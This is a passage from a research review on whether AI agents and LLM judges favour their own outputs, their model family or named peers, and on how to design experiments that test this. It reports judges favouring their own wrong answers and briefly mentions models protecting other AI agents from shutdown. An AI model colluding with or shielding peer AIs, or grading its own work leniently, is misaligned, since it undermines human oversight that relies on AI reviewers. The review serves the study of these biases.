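For products, a model's own text averaged 78.8 percent and other models' text averaged 77.5 percent. The difference was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 points for films. Across all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could be zero. The experiment would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points, but it can't rule out one of 2 or 3. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its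 business. The counts are public.

G. and Lindsey also tested two of the five models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and found that each made more concentrated predictions on its own text. A model can therefore process its own writing differently without choosing it noticeably more often. If the same pattern holds for corrections as for product descriptions, familiarity would make the coding agent favour an AI reviewer's wording over a person's, but would hardly make it favour the wording of a copy of itself over that of a different model.

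### Judges that share a mistake

In the product experiment, the competing descriptions presented the same facts. When texts give different answers to a question, the judge's own beliefs matter more. According to a reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's summary of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, this could produce self-preference because a judge grades an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and comparing. Two copies of a model are more likely to give the same answer, so each is more likely to mark the other's answer as right. The same would be true of a person grading their own earlier exam.

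*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested whether judges are more generous to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model using their choices on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the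 questions (51 percent against 41).

Judges recognising their own model's work doesn't explain this pattern well, since they also favoured similar models from other makers. A natural explanation is that judges favour models that give the same answers they would, because the similarity measure compared the models' choices, not their wording. But models that make similar choices may also write alike, so the correlation doesn't rule out a preference for familiar writing.

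An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, which Żatuchin reanalysed, also fits this explanation. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a document collection and one written by a model. The bias towards the model-written passage was about 15 points stronger when the model answering the question had written it. A passage that a model writes to answer a question repeats what the model already believes, so the models may have been favouring their own beliefs. With only four models, this result is barely significant at the 5 percent level.

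### Whether the preferred answer is better

A simpler explanation for self-preference is that the model's own answer is better. A strong model that compares its answers with those of weaker models should usually choose its own. To show that a judge favours its own work, a researcher must compare the judge's preferences with an independent measure of quality.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human experts for this. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained annotators score each one on six qualities, such as helpfulness and logical correctness. The nine models then scored the same answers. The researchers fitted this equation to the judges' scores:

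judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ × own + λ_F × family + η_d + ε

S is the annotators' average score for the answer, βⱼ is how strongly judge j's scores follow S, and δⱼ is how generous that judge is in general. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γⱼ is the judge's self-bias. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote the answer, so λ_F is that family's bias. The remaining terms are a shared baseline (α), an adjustment for the quality being scored (η_d) and unexplained variation (ε).

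Suppose βⱼ is 0.8, γⱼ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If the annotators score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives another family's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. If the judge's own answer were better, its higher S would account for the deserved part of the difference.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 when most scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But the strongest models' scores differed by similar amounts, so the bias could change their ranking.

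The equation can't show what causes the bias. If a judge and a related model share a style or a false belief that the annotators dislike, the extra credit appears as self-bias or family bias. The annotators may also miss real differences in quality, which would inflate both estimates. The main results held when the researchers replaced the annotators' scores with those of judges from other families.

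Żatuchin summarises two 2026 studies that also found family bias. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of open-weight models, with no judge scoring its own output, and found that judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp and colleagues used physicians as the reference on clinical questions and found same-family advantages of 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Gemma models. Judges' bias towards their own output is less consistent. When Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of equally good answers, eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's.

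Questions with known answers allow a more direct check. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual questions and code. On maths questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, the largest Qwen judge was correct about 97 percent of the time when it preferred its own. But a model that is right in 90 percent of such disputes could reach 90 percent by always choosing its own answer, so the result supports the simpler explanation less strongly than it seems to.

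When the same Qwen judge was wrong and another model was right, the judge still preferred its own answer 86 percent of the time in maths and 73 percent of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but tended to stand by them more often.

Even this may not be favouritism, because a model that answers a question wrongly can also misjudge other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer only because it finds the question hard, it should vote for the other model's wrong answer about equally often. The table shows the average probability of a vote for the judge's own wrong answer on MMLU, and how far this exceeded the probability of a vote for another model's wrong answer.

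| Judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Excess over others' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.8% | 7.3 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | −12.6 points |

Across all the experiments, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline, so most of what earlier work had called self-preference was due to difficulty with the question. Some of the largest judges still showed a substantial excess, although each of these results is based on only 50 to 210 questions.

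Shared answers may account for part of that excess, since another model's wrong answer may differ from the judge's. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results. Some judges may therefore favour something in their own explanations besides the conclusion, such as the wording or the steps of the argument.

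Reasoning before the verdict doesn't reliably reduce judges' bias towards their own answers. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects with the stricter baseline, and the Qwen models often became more biased.

### From judging to accepting a correction

A judge compares finished answers, which is closer to the reviewer's job than to the receiver's. If the reviewer shares the coding agent's mistake about the loop, it will probably approve the faulty fix and never send a correction. Research on judges therefore gives good reason to worry about errors a same-origin reviewer misses. It is weaker evidence on whether a receiver would yield to such a reviewer, because the receiver must also give up its own answer.

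Copies of a model tend to give the same answers, which could even make a receiver resist a copy's correction. The correction contradicts what the receiver just concluded, so a receiver that checks it by repeating its earlier reasoning will probably reject it. But if the receiver's first answer was unusual for its model and the copy gives the usual one, the receiver may reach the copy's answer on a second attempt and accept the correction, whether or not it is right.

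*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in text from an outside source, such as a user. Models often corrected the outside error but left their own uncorrected. The benchmark measured the rate of this "blind spot" at 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the rate averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models and that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 percent.

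The more likely explanation is that a model in the middle of an answer tends to continue it. If the models had been defending their own work, one neutral word should not have made so much difference. Nobody offered these models a correction, so the experiment measures how well they notice errors unprompted, not how they respond to a reviewer.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that seeing a correct worked answer made a model less susceptible to wrong advice, and that it mattered little whose answer it was said to be. The researchers presented the answer either as the model's own previous turn or as "another participant's worked solution", then showed the model a note recommending a wrong answer. When the note gave no reasons, the worked answer reduced the note's effect by 22.3 points if it appeared as the model's own and by 22.2 if it appeared as someone else's. When the note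 gave reasons, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points.

The model was also less likely to correct a wrong answer when it could see its earlier reasoning. A note giving only the right answer led it to correct itself 80.2 percent of the time when that reasoning was hidden, and 23.3 percent when it was visible. Some of that gap appeared even without advice, but after allowing for this the drop was still 40 points. When the reasoning was visible, adding a valid reason to the note raised the correction rate from 23.3 to 71.4 percent. A coding agent that still has its flawed reasoning in the conversation may therefore ignore a reviewer that says only "the fault is in the counting function", but accept the same claim with an explanation.

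Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether a model resists valid corrections to its own draft more than another model does. They used tasks whose instructions a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. For each draft that broke an instruction, they found one edit that fixed the fault without breaking anything else. The model that had written the draft decided, within its original conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation, without knowing who had written the draft.

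Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3 percent of the valid edits and the other models rejected 20.4 percent. The difference was −5.1 points (95 percent interval −12.9 to 2.7), so there was no sign that models defended their own work. But some of the other models were much stricter than others, with rejection rates from 8.8 to 43.6 percent depending on whose drafts they judged, and a strict comparison model can make a defensive author seem open to correction. The experiment also included only valid edits, so it measured Receptivity but not whether models were better or worse at refusing bad edits to their own work. The four models were all mid-tier, and the faults were much simpler than most bugs.

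Both experiments test how strongly a model holds to an earlier answer. A test of favouritism towards same-origin reviewers would need to vary which model wrote the correction, and neither experiment did. The argument swap by Laustsen and colleagues comes closer. If models yielded more readily to their own writing, both models should have changed their positions more when their own argument was presented as a peer's, but only gpt-oss-20B did.

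## Experiments that keep the message and change the sender

To test whether a sender's identity matters, a researcher can show an agent the same correction, word for word, under different names. With the coding agent, the researcher would save its conversation at the point where the review arrives and restart it from there many times, changing only the line that names the reviewer. If the agent undid its fix more often under one name than another, over enough runs to rule out chance, the name must have caused the difference.

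### Four labels for one message

Suppose the coding agent runs on model X and has two reviewers, one built on X and one on model Y. The researcher can label each reviewer's message in four ways.

| Label | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| True name | How the agent behaves in ordinary use |
| No name | Whether showing a name changes anything |
| Swapped name (X's message appears under Y's name, and the reverse) | Whether the agent responds to the name or to the text |
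| Placebo, such as "Reviewer Green" | Whether a name without any meaning has the same effect |

If every message carries its real sender's name, researchers can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the text. For example, an agent might accept 70 percent of model X's corrections and 56 percent of model Y's when both are labeled correctly. The 14-point gap might come from the names, the writing or the quality of the corrections. The researchers then swap the names, and the agent accepts 60 percent of X's corrections and 66 percent of Y's. X's name therefore raises acceptance by 10 points whichever model wrote the message, and X's authorship raises it by 4 points whichever name is on the message.

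Comparing against an unlabelled message helps to show whether the agent gives extra credit to X or marks Y down. But removing the name also removes any sign that the reviewer has one, so a placebo name with no reputation is often a better baseline. A placebo such as "Green" can also become a group label if the researcher tells the agent that it is Green too, as in the experiments with coloured groups.

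Del Giudice and colleagues used all four labels in their voting games. The agents split into groups by label whether the labels were true model family names, false ones, or colours that replaced the names, so the division didn't depend on any model's reputation.

### Names with a reputation

Real model names can strongly affect how models judge a text, for reasons that have little to do with favouring their own work. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then voted for the best of the three posts on each title. The models saw the posts without names, with true names and with two sets of false names.

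Claude voted for its own posts 46.7 percent of the time when they had no name on them, 60 percent when they were labeled "Claude", 54.2 percent when they were labeled "ChatGPT" and 18.5 percent when they were labeled "Gemini". Gemini voted for its own posts 45.3 percent of the time without names, 11.3 percent under its own name and 51.4 percent under Claude's, so a preference for its own name can't explain its votes. All three models seem to have treated "Claude" as a sign of high quality and "Gemini" as a sign of low quality.

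The experiment changed all three names at once, which makes the size of each effect uncertain. When Claude's posts appeared under Gemini's name, ChatGPT's posts appeared under Claude's, so Claude's posts lost a favorable name and competed against posts that had gained it. Voting for a single winner also magnifies small preferences. The votes shifted by up to 50 points, but ratings of qualities such as coherence shifted by at most 12. Saraf and colleagues used only ten titles and reported no significance tests.

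A source's reputation can be good evidence. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same meaning, attributed to different news outlets, journals or shops. In one test, models chose papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when the subject was health, but only 19 percent when it was computer vision. That difference is reasonable if the journal's name is the only information available, because the journal specializes in medicine.

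Other results in the same study are harder to defend. Models judged an outlet differently depending on whether its label gave its age or its founding year, which convey the same information. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name and 53 percent under its social-media handle. A researcher who tests only one version of a name may therefore miss a preference.

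For each of 3,855 news events, Khan and colleagues also gave models three real articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles many of the models chose. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. A similar instruction did reduce GPT-4o's preference for peers with personas like its own. Reputations learned in training may be harder to set aside than a persona from the prompt, but nobody has compared the two directly.

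The effect also varies greatly between tasks. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and scientific papers. They paired items that met the same requirements, one from a website the model usually preferred and one from a website it usually avoided, then swapped the websites' names. The preferred name raised an item's chance of selection in every model and on every task, by between 2.5 points (Llama 4 Scout choosing hotels) and 64.7 points (Llama 4 Maverick choosing products).

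The senders in these experiments were publishers and shops rather than peers, and the models had no answer of their own to give up. The results show how strongly a familiar name can influence a model, but a reviewer's name might affect an agent differently when the agent has just reported a bug as fixed.

### "Your own" and "another model's"

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that a real model name identifies a text as the judge's own or another's and also carries a reputation. They therefore named no models and told each of ten LLM judges only that a piece of work was its own or that it came from another language model. The label was true half of the time.

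The judges scored lists of 20 story elements that a model had picked from 200 ready-made sentences, so the lists contained no writing by the model. The researchers paired lists that a judge had scored almost equally when they were unlabeled. On a seven-point scale, judges scored the same list 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled as their own. Whether they had actually made the list changed the score by only 0.02, which could easily be chance.

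All ten judges scored lists higher when the lists were labelled as their own than when they were labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores for unlabelled lists, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other model" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "other model" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but less under the "own" label.

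In debates, labels showing whose answer is whose usually make agents more likely to accept corrections from others, even though some judges favour their own work. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, ran debates between copies of the same model. After a disagreement, each agent read its own earlier answer and one peer's, then answered again. The ordinary prompt identified which answer was the agent's own, while the anonymised prompt presented both as the opinions of unnamed agents.

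For each version, let C be the share of disagreements after which the agent gives the peer's earlier answer, and O the share after which it repeats its own. The identity bias coefficient compares the gap between them with and without labels:

identity bias coefficient = (C − O with labels) − (C − O without labels)

A positive value means the labels make the agent yield more to its peer, and a negative value means they make it hold on to its own answer more.

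The subtraction matters because an agent may have good reasons to prefer one of the answers. Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as weights on the possible answers. The agent adds some weight to its own earlier answer and some to its peer's, then picks each answer with a probability proportional to its total weight. Suppose it starts with 5 units on its own answer, 3 on the peer's and 2 on the rest. With labels, it adds 1 unit to its own answer and 3 to the peer's. Each then has 6 of the 14 units, so C and O are both 43 percent and the agent looks even-handed.

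Without labels, it adds 2 units to each. Its own answer has 7 units and the peer's has 5, so O is 50 percent and C is 36 percent. The coefficient is 0 − (−14), or 14 points. The labels had made the agent yield more than its own reasons justified, although it didn't favour the peer's answer overall. This calculation assumes that hiding the labels doesn't change the total weight the agent adds.

The coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of five models and four sets of questions. Both exceptions came from Mistral-7B. The largest value was 58.4 points, for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. That model switched to its peer's answer in 80 percent of disagreements with labels and 51 percent without them, and it kept its own answer in 19 percent with labels and 49 percent without.

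An even split is to be expected from anonymous copies, because neither copy's answer is better on average. Hiding the labels also protected right answers more than it hindered corrections. Qwen2.5-32B abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64 percent less often, and accepted a right correction 15 percent less often. On the same general exam, the instructions to stand firm did worse, lowering Receptivity more than they raised Resistance.

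But the two prompts differ in more than their labels. In the examples that Choi and colleagues print, the ordinary prompt gives the agent its latest opinion and asks it to update its response based on the other agents' opinions. The anonymised prompt lists both answers as opinions to consider. Agents may therefore yield partly because the ordinary prompt asks them to take the others' views into account. An experiment could keep that request the same and swap the labels, so that the peer's answer appears as the agent's own. The coefficient measures how an agent weighs a peer against itself. Every peer in the main experiments was a copy of the agent, so the coefficient can't show whether the agent would favour a copy over a different model.

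### Hiding only some of the names

Agents may see a peer's name in several places. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) studied this in TRUST, a system that rates political statements. A fact-checking model, identified by name, first sends background information to three agents with different roles. Each agent then scores the statement on its argument, respect for others and emotional appeal. If their scores differ enough, each agent sees the other two agents' scores, reasons and model names and may revise its own scores.

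Dietrich adapted the identity bias coefficient to numerical scores. The coefficient is how far each agent moves towards the average of its two peers when names are visible, minus how far it moves when names are hidden. For example, when GPT-5.2 lowered a score from 0 to −1 after its peers had given −1 and 0, that counted as +1. The experiment covered 30 statements, with five runs of each. In three of the four groups, one model played all three roles.

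| Models in the three roles | Coefficient, peers' names hidden | Coefficient, fact-checker's name hidden too | Change when the fully visible condition was run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 only | −0.009 | +0.030 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | −0.018 | +0.037 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5.2 only | +0.003 | +0.087 | 0.009 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 | 0.037 |

The data only weakly support Dietrich's conclusion that the two sources of names push agents in opposite directions, so that hiding only one can conceal a bias. Hiding only the peers' names tests only those names, so a result near zero suggests that they had little effect, not that two effects cancelled out. None of the coefficients is statistically significant, as Dietrich acknowledges. The last column shows how much the average movement changed between two sets of runs in which every name was visible. For Gemini and the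 mixed group, repeating this condition changed the result more than hiding all the names did.

There is better evidence that a single remaining identifier matters. Song, Park and colleagues hid both the web addresses and the source names in search results, then restored only the addresses. In nine of the eleven models, restoring the addresses accounted for more than 80 percent of the increase in the gap between preferred and avoided websites. A researcher who removes the reviewer's name from the coding agent's prompt should therefore also look for it in file paths, email addresses and the signatures on code changes.

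### When the difference is not significant

A difference that isn't statistically significant could still be large. For example, if the coding agent ran 100 times under each name and accepted 62 corrections from X and 55 from Y, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about −7 to 21 points. That result would be consistent with no favouritism or with a 20-point preference for X.

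To show that any bias is small, researchers need an equivalence test. Before the experiment, they choose the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If that is 5 percentage points, the test checks whether the data rule out differences of 5 points or more in either direction. At the usual 5 percent significance level, they do if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. The example fails because its 90 percent interval runs from about −4 to 18. With 2,000 runs per name and acceptance rates of 60.5 and 59.5 percent, the interval would run from −1.5 to 3.5, and the names would pass as equivalent.

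Such tests need many runs. If the agent's true acceptance rate is 60 percent under both names, the researcher needs about 1,650 independent runs per name for an 80 percent chance of passing with a margin of 5 points. A margin of 2 points would require over 10,000 per name. Whether a result passes can also depend on the margin chosen. Żatuchin's result on self-preference has a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so it would pass with a margin of 5 points but not 3.

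A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter, for example if 10,000 runs per name showed a gap of 2 points and the margin was 5. Researchers should therefore report the interval along with the verdict. Song, Park and colleagues call a website neutral if they lack enough evidence of a preference either way, and state that this doesn't mean the preference is zero.

### Keeping everything else the same

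A message's style may reveal its author even when no name is given. In a swapped design, each text appears under both names, so differences in style cancel out on average. But a label that doesn't fit the style may be less believable and have a weaker effect. One remedy is to have a third model rewrite every message. Chae and colleagues did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, in a follow-up experiment on 90 research proposals. The "own" label still raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.1.

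After a message is rewritten, its content can still identify the model that produced it. A simple classifier matched lists of story elements to the right one of ten models 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance, even though the models had written none of the sentences. A reviewer that often blames counting functions might be just as recognisable after another model rewrites its comments. The rewriting model can also drop a technical detail or make a cautious claim sound certain. The researcher should therefore check that the new version describes the same fault and repair as the original, and then use that version under every sender's name.

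The receiver may also recognise that it is in a test. This is likely if it sees the same correction twice in one conversation under different names, or if the prompt draws unusual attention to the reviewer's model. Each conversation should therefore contain only one version, with the name where the review tool would normally print it. Asking the agent whether names influence it can't replace the experiment, because its answer may not match its behaviour. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Mini directly, it seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers, but it gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between articles.

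When the agent reads several messages, their order can bias the result. If X's review always came first, an agent that tended to follow the first review would seem to favour X. Song, Park and colleagues showed each pair of items four times, once for each combination of order and name assignment, so a preference for the first position couldn't affect the average.

Repeated runs on the same bug also add less information than runs on new bugs. If the coding agent handles 20 bugs 50 times each, and results for the same bug have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 runs estimate its acceptance rate about as precisely as 64 runs on 64 different bugs. Using the same bugs under both names helps because it removes differences in how persuasive each correction is. But the effect of a name may also vary from bug to bug, and more runs on the same 20 bugs can't show how it would vary on others. The researcher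 should therefore resample whole bugs when calculating uncertainty, as Song, Park and colleagues did with whole search requests.

The same applies to models. When Chae and colleagues combined all ten judges in a test without labels, the judges appeared to score their own lists 0.18 points higher than other models' lists, after allowing for quality. But two of the judges had given nearly everything the same few scores, and without them the difference was 0.003 points. More runs of the same ten judges wouldn't have revealed that the result depended on those two.

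### AI peers and human peers

Testing whether the coding agent favours other AIs requires comparing how often it accepts corrections from "an AI reviewer" and "a human reviewer", as well as from an unnamed one. Suppose it accepts 45 percent of corrections without a name, 60 percent from an AI reviewer and 61 percent from a human one. The 15-point gap between the first two is then no evidence of favouritism towards AI, because the agent is responding to being told who the reviewer is. When researchers repeated an experiment in which models had protected other AI agents from being shut down, they found no clear difference between protecting an AI agent from shutdown and protecting a human employee from dismissal.

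The human and AI labels must also imply the same competence, so "a human reviewer" is a fairer match for "an AI reviewer" than "a human expert". A long, neatly organised review may not seem plausible as a human's work, so the researcher should use reviews written by people and by models, and show each under both labels.

### Why a name matters

Even a perfect experiment of this kind shows only that the sender's name changed the agent's decision. The agent may have used the name as evidence of reliability, or it may have favoured that sender whether or not it was reliable.

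In the shopping experiments, favouritism is hard to separate from beliefs about missing information. When a request specified a price but a product's description didn't give one, some models explained that they had chosen a shop because it was usually cheap. Song, Park and colleagues then added the same suitable price to both products. The preference for the favoured shop fell in all five models they tested, so the models had apparently used the shop's name to fill in the missing information. The drop ranged from 28.3 points in Tulu-3-8B to 2.8 in Qwen3.5-27B, which still chose the preferred shop about 94 percent of the time. The remaining preference could be favouritism or reflect beliefs about something else missing from the description, such as delivery or returns.

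Even a placebo name can become evidence if it often appears with the better option. The same researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products, using invented shop names. Before training, the models showed no preference between the names. When one name appeared on the better product in 80 percent of the training examples, the models later chose that name 70 to 75 percent of the time when the products were equally good. They had learned a real pattern and then applied it where it no longer helped. Likewise, if "Reviewer Green" happens to be right several times during a long session, its name is no longer meaningless to the coding agent.

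In the opening example, X's name raised acceptance by 10 points. Swapping the names would not show whether the increase came from an accurate belief about reviewers built on X, a false one, or a lower standard for those reviewers.

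## Experiments that set a peer's record against its likeness to the receiver

If a coding agent accepts more corrections from reviewers built on its own model, the reason may be that those reviewers have been right more often, or that the agent favours reviewers like itself. To find out which, a researcher can give some similar reviewers a poor record and some dissimilar ones a good record.

### Varying record and likeness separately

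If the coding agent runs on model X, the experiment needs four reviewers, two labelled as built on model X and two as built on model Y. In each pair, one reviewer has been right on 16 of its last 20 corrections and the other on 8 of 20, which gives beta scores of 0.77 and 0.41.

The agent first goes through these past disputes, with test results showing who was right in each. Without the results, it would have to judge reviewers by whether they agreed with it.

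The agent then works on new bugs, and every reviewer's corrections are right half the time. This even split lets the researcher measure Receptivity and Resistance with the same precision for every reviewer. The same corrections appear under all four reviewers' names in different runs, so a difference in acceptance can't come from the text. The agent gets no test results in this phase, because it would learn from them that all four reviewers were now right only half the time.

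The most informative comparison is between the reliable reviewer built on Y and the unreliable one built on X. An agent will accept more corrections from the reviewer built on Y if it relies mainly on the record, and more from the one built on X if it relies mainly on likeness. An agent that follows the record may still have a weaker preference for reviewers like itself, which would show up when two reviewers have equal records.

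### People choosing advisers by their politics

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, ran an experiment much like this on American adults. Participants decided whether coloured shapes were "blaps" and said whether they agreed with various political statements. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four sources, which were presented as earlier participants but were actually programs. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political statements and two on 20 percent. In each pair, one source gave the right answer for 80 percent of the shapes and the other for 50 percent.

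Participants saw 20 of each source's answers about which shapes were "blaps" and learned whether each answer was right. The researchers had decided at random which shapes were blaps, so nobody could work out the answers. All four sources also agreed with the participant on about half of the shapes, so their records of right and wrong answers were the only useful evidence for preferring one source over another.

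Participants then judged 120 new shapes. For each one, they gave an answer, chose which of two sources to consult, and could change their answer after seeing that source's answer. The table gives results from the original experiment and a repeat with new participants. Someone with no preference would consult each source 25 percent of the time.

| Source | Share of consultations (original / repeat) | Answers changed when the source disagreed (original / repeat) |
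|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, 80% accurate | 33% / 33% | 62% / 58% |
| Similar politics, 50% accurate | 30% / 27% | 57% / 45% |
| Different politics, 80% accurate | 24% / 23% | 58% / 52% |
| Different politics, 50% accurate | 13% / 18% | 42% / 41% |

In the original experiment, participants consulted the accurate source with different politics less often than the source that shared their politics but was no more accurate than a coin flip. The replication found a smaller gap in the same direction, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Averaged over accurate and inaccurate sources, the preference for similar politics was clear in both experiments.

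The last column shows something closer to a correction, because the participant had already given an answer that the source contradicted. The accurate source with different politics had at least as much influence as the like-minded guesser, so likeness mattered more for whom people asked than for whether they accepted the answer. But participants heard only from the sources they had chosen, so each source's figure mostly leaves out people who distrusted it.

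People also misjudged the sources' skill. Before choosing whom to consult, they rated the like-minded guesser's competence at 69 out of 100 in the original experiment and 67 in the repeat, compared with 63 and 62 for the accurate source with different politics. Once Marks and colleagues adjusted for these ratings, political likeness no longer predicted how often participants changed their answers. This suggests that participants wrongly believed like-minded sources were good at the task, rather than holding them to a lower standard. The evidence is indirect, since participants may have rated a source generously because they liked it. More than half of the effect of political likeness on whom people consulted remained after the adjustment, so false beliefs about skill may not fully explain that choice.

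The selection of participants may have exaggerated the effect of politics. People continued to the second stage only if they correctly identified which sources were similar to them, but they didn't have to show that they had noticed which sources were accurate. This requirement excluded 57 of 154 people in the original experiment and 85 of 186 in the repeat.

### Children choosing between accents

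Young children prefer informants who speak like them, but a very short record can reverse this preference. In *Accuracy Trumps Accent in Children's Endorsement of Object Labels*, Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) showed 61 English-speaking children videos of two women, one with an American accent and one with a Spanish accent, who gave different names to unfamiliar objects. The women then named four familiar objects, such as a spoon and a doll. One got them all right and the other got them all wrong. The table shows how often children chose the woman with the American accent when deciding whom to ask or believe about unfamiliar objects.

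| Age | Before the familiar objects | After she got them right | After she got them wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 73% | 49% |
| 4 | 70% | 88% | 30% |
| 5 | 78% | 80% | 25% |

The 4- and 5-year-olds mostly switched to the woman with the Spanish accent when she was the accurate one. The 3-year-olds lost their preference for the American accent but didn't switch. Each percentage in the last two columns comes from only about ten children. In a second experiment with 72 four-year-olds, the children preferred a woman who got three of the four familiar objects right over one who got one right, whichever accent she had.

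Accent still affected how children explained mistakes. When asked to choose between two explanations, most said that the woman with the American accent had been "just pretending" when she called a brush a plate, and that the woman with the Spanish accent "didn't know" the word. A receiver that excused similar peers in this way could see an accurate record of their mistakes and still misjudge how reliable they are.

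In other studies with children, accuracy had less effect when social characteristics could also influence the choice. In their review *Children's Selective Trust*, Tong, Wang and Li (2019) found that 4-year-olds typically preferred the more accurate informant by 0.80 standard deviations when choosing whom to ask and 0.96 when choosing whom to believe. When the informants also had such characteristics, the typical effects were −0.03 and −0.17, so the preference for accuracy had disappeared. In an experiment described in *Living in a digital ecology*, 3- and 4-year-olds trusted robots and voice assistants according to their past accuracy, but generally trusted humans even after those humans had been wrong.

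*(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* criticises the method, citing research in which children's choices changed with the order of presentation or the child's mood, although the group still favoured the accurate informant. The children in these experiments also had no answer of their own to give up, so their choices show whom they prefer to learn from but not whether they would accept a correction.

### Coding agents told that a rival is better

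*The Quiet Bundling*, a 2026 report on commercial coding agents, describes an experiment testing whether agents would give up their own maker's software library when told that a rival's was better. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, each wrote programs that had to call an AI model. When free to choose, Claude Code used Anthropic's library more than 80 percent of the time and Codex used OpenAI's essentially every time. The researchers then told each agent that the rival's library was faster and better documented, and gave made-up benchmark figures. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code still chose Anthropic's library 88 percent of the time.

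The software around the model seems to have caused this apparent strong preference. When the researchers ran Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code, it chose Anthropic's library only 22 percent of the time when given a free choice and 16 percent when told that OpenAI's was better. Claude Code includes a description of a "skill" for working with Anthropic's library, and the model's explanation of one of its choices cited that description. Its output also included the reasonable suspicion that the benchmarks "seem designed to push toward OpenAI".

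The agents behaved similarly when they had to choose a model as the judge in an evaluation. Claude Code chose Claude 92 percent of the time even when the prompt recommended a competitor, but Opus 4.6 did so only 7 percent of the time through the API. Researchers who test the coding agent should therefore also run its model without the surrounding software, because they could otherwise mistake a developer's instruction for the model's own favouritism.

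Neither agent gave noticeably better grades to code attributed to its own maker's model. The preference appeared when agents chose a product or a judge, but not when they reviewed work. The agents also saw a claim about quality instead of a record, and none had to give up an answer.

### Stingy insiders and generous outsiders

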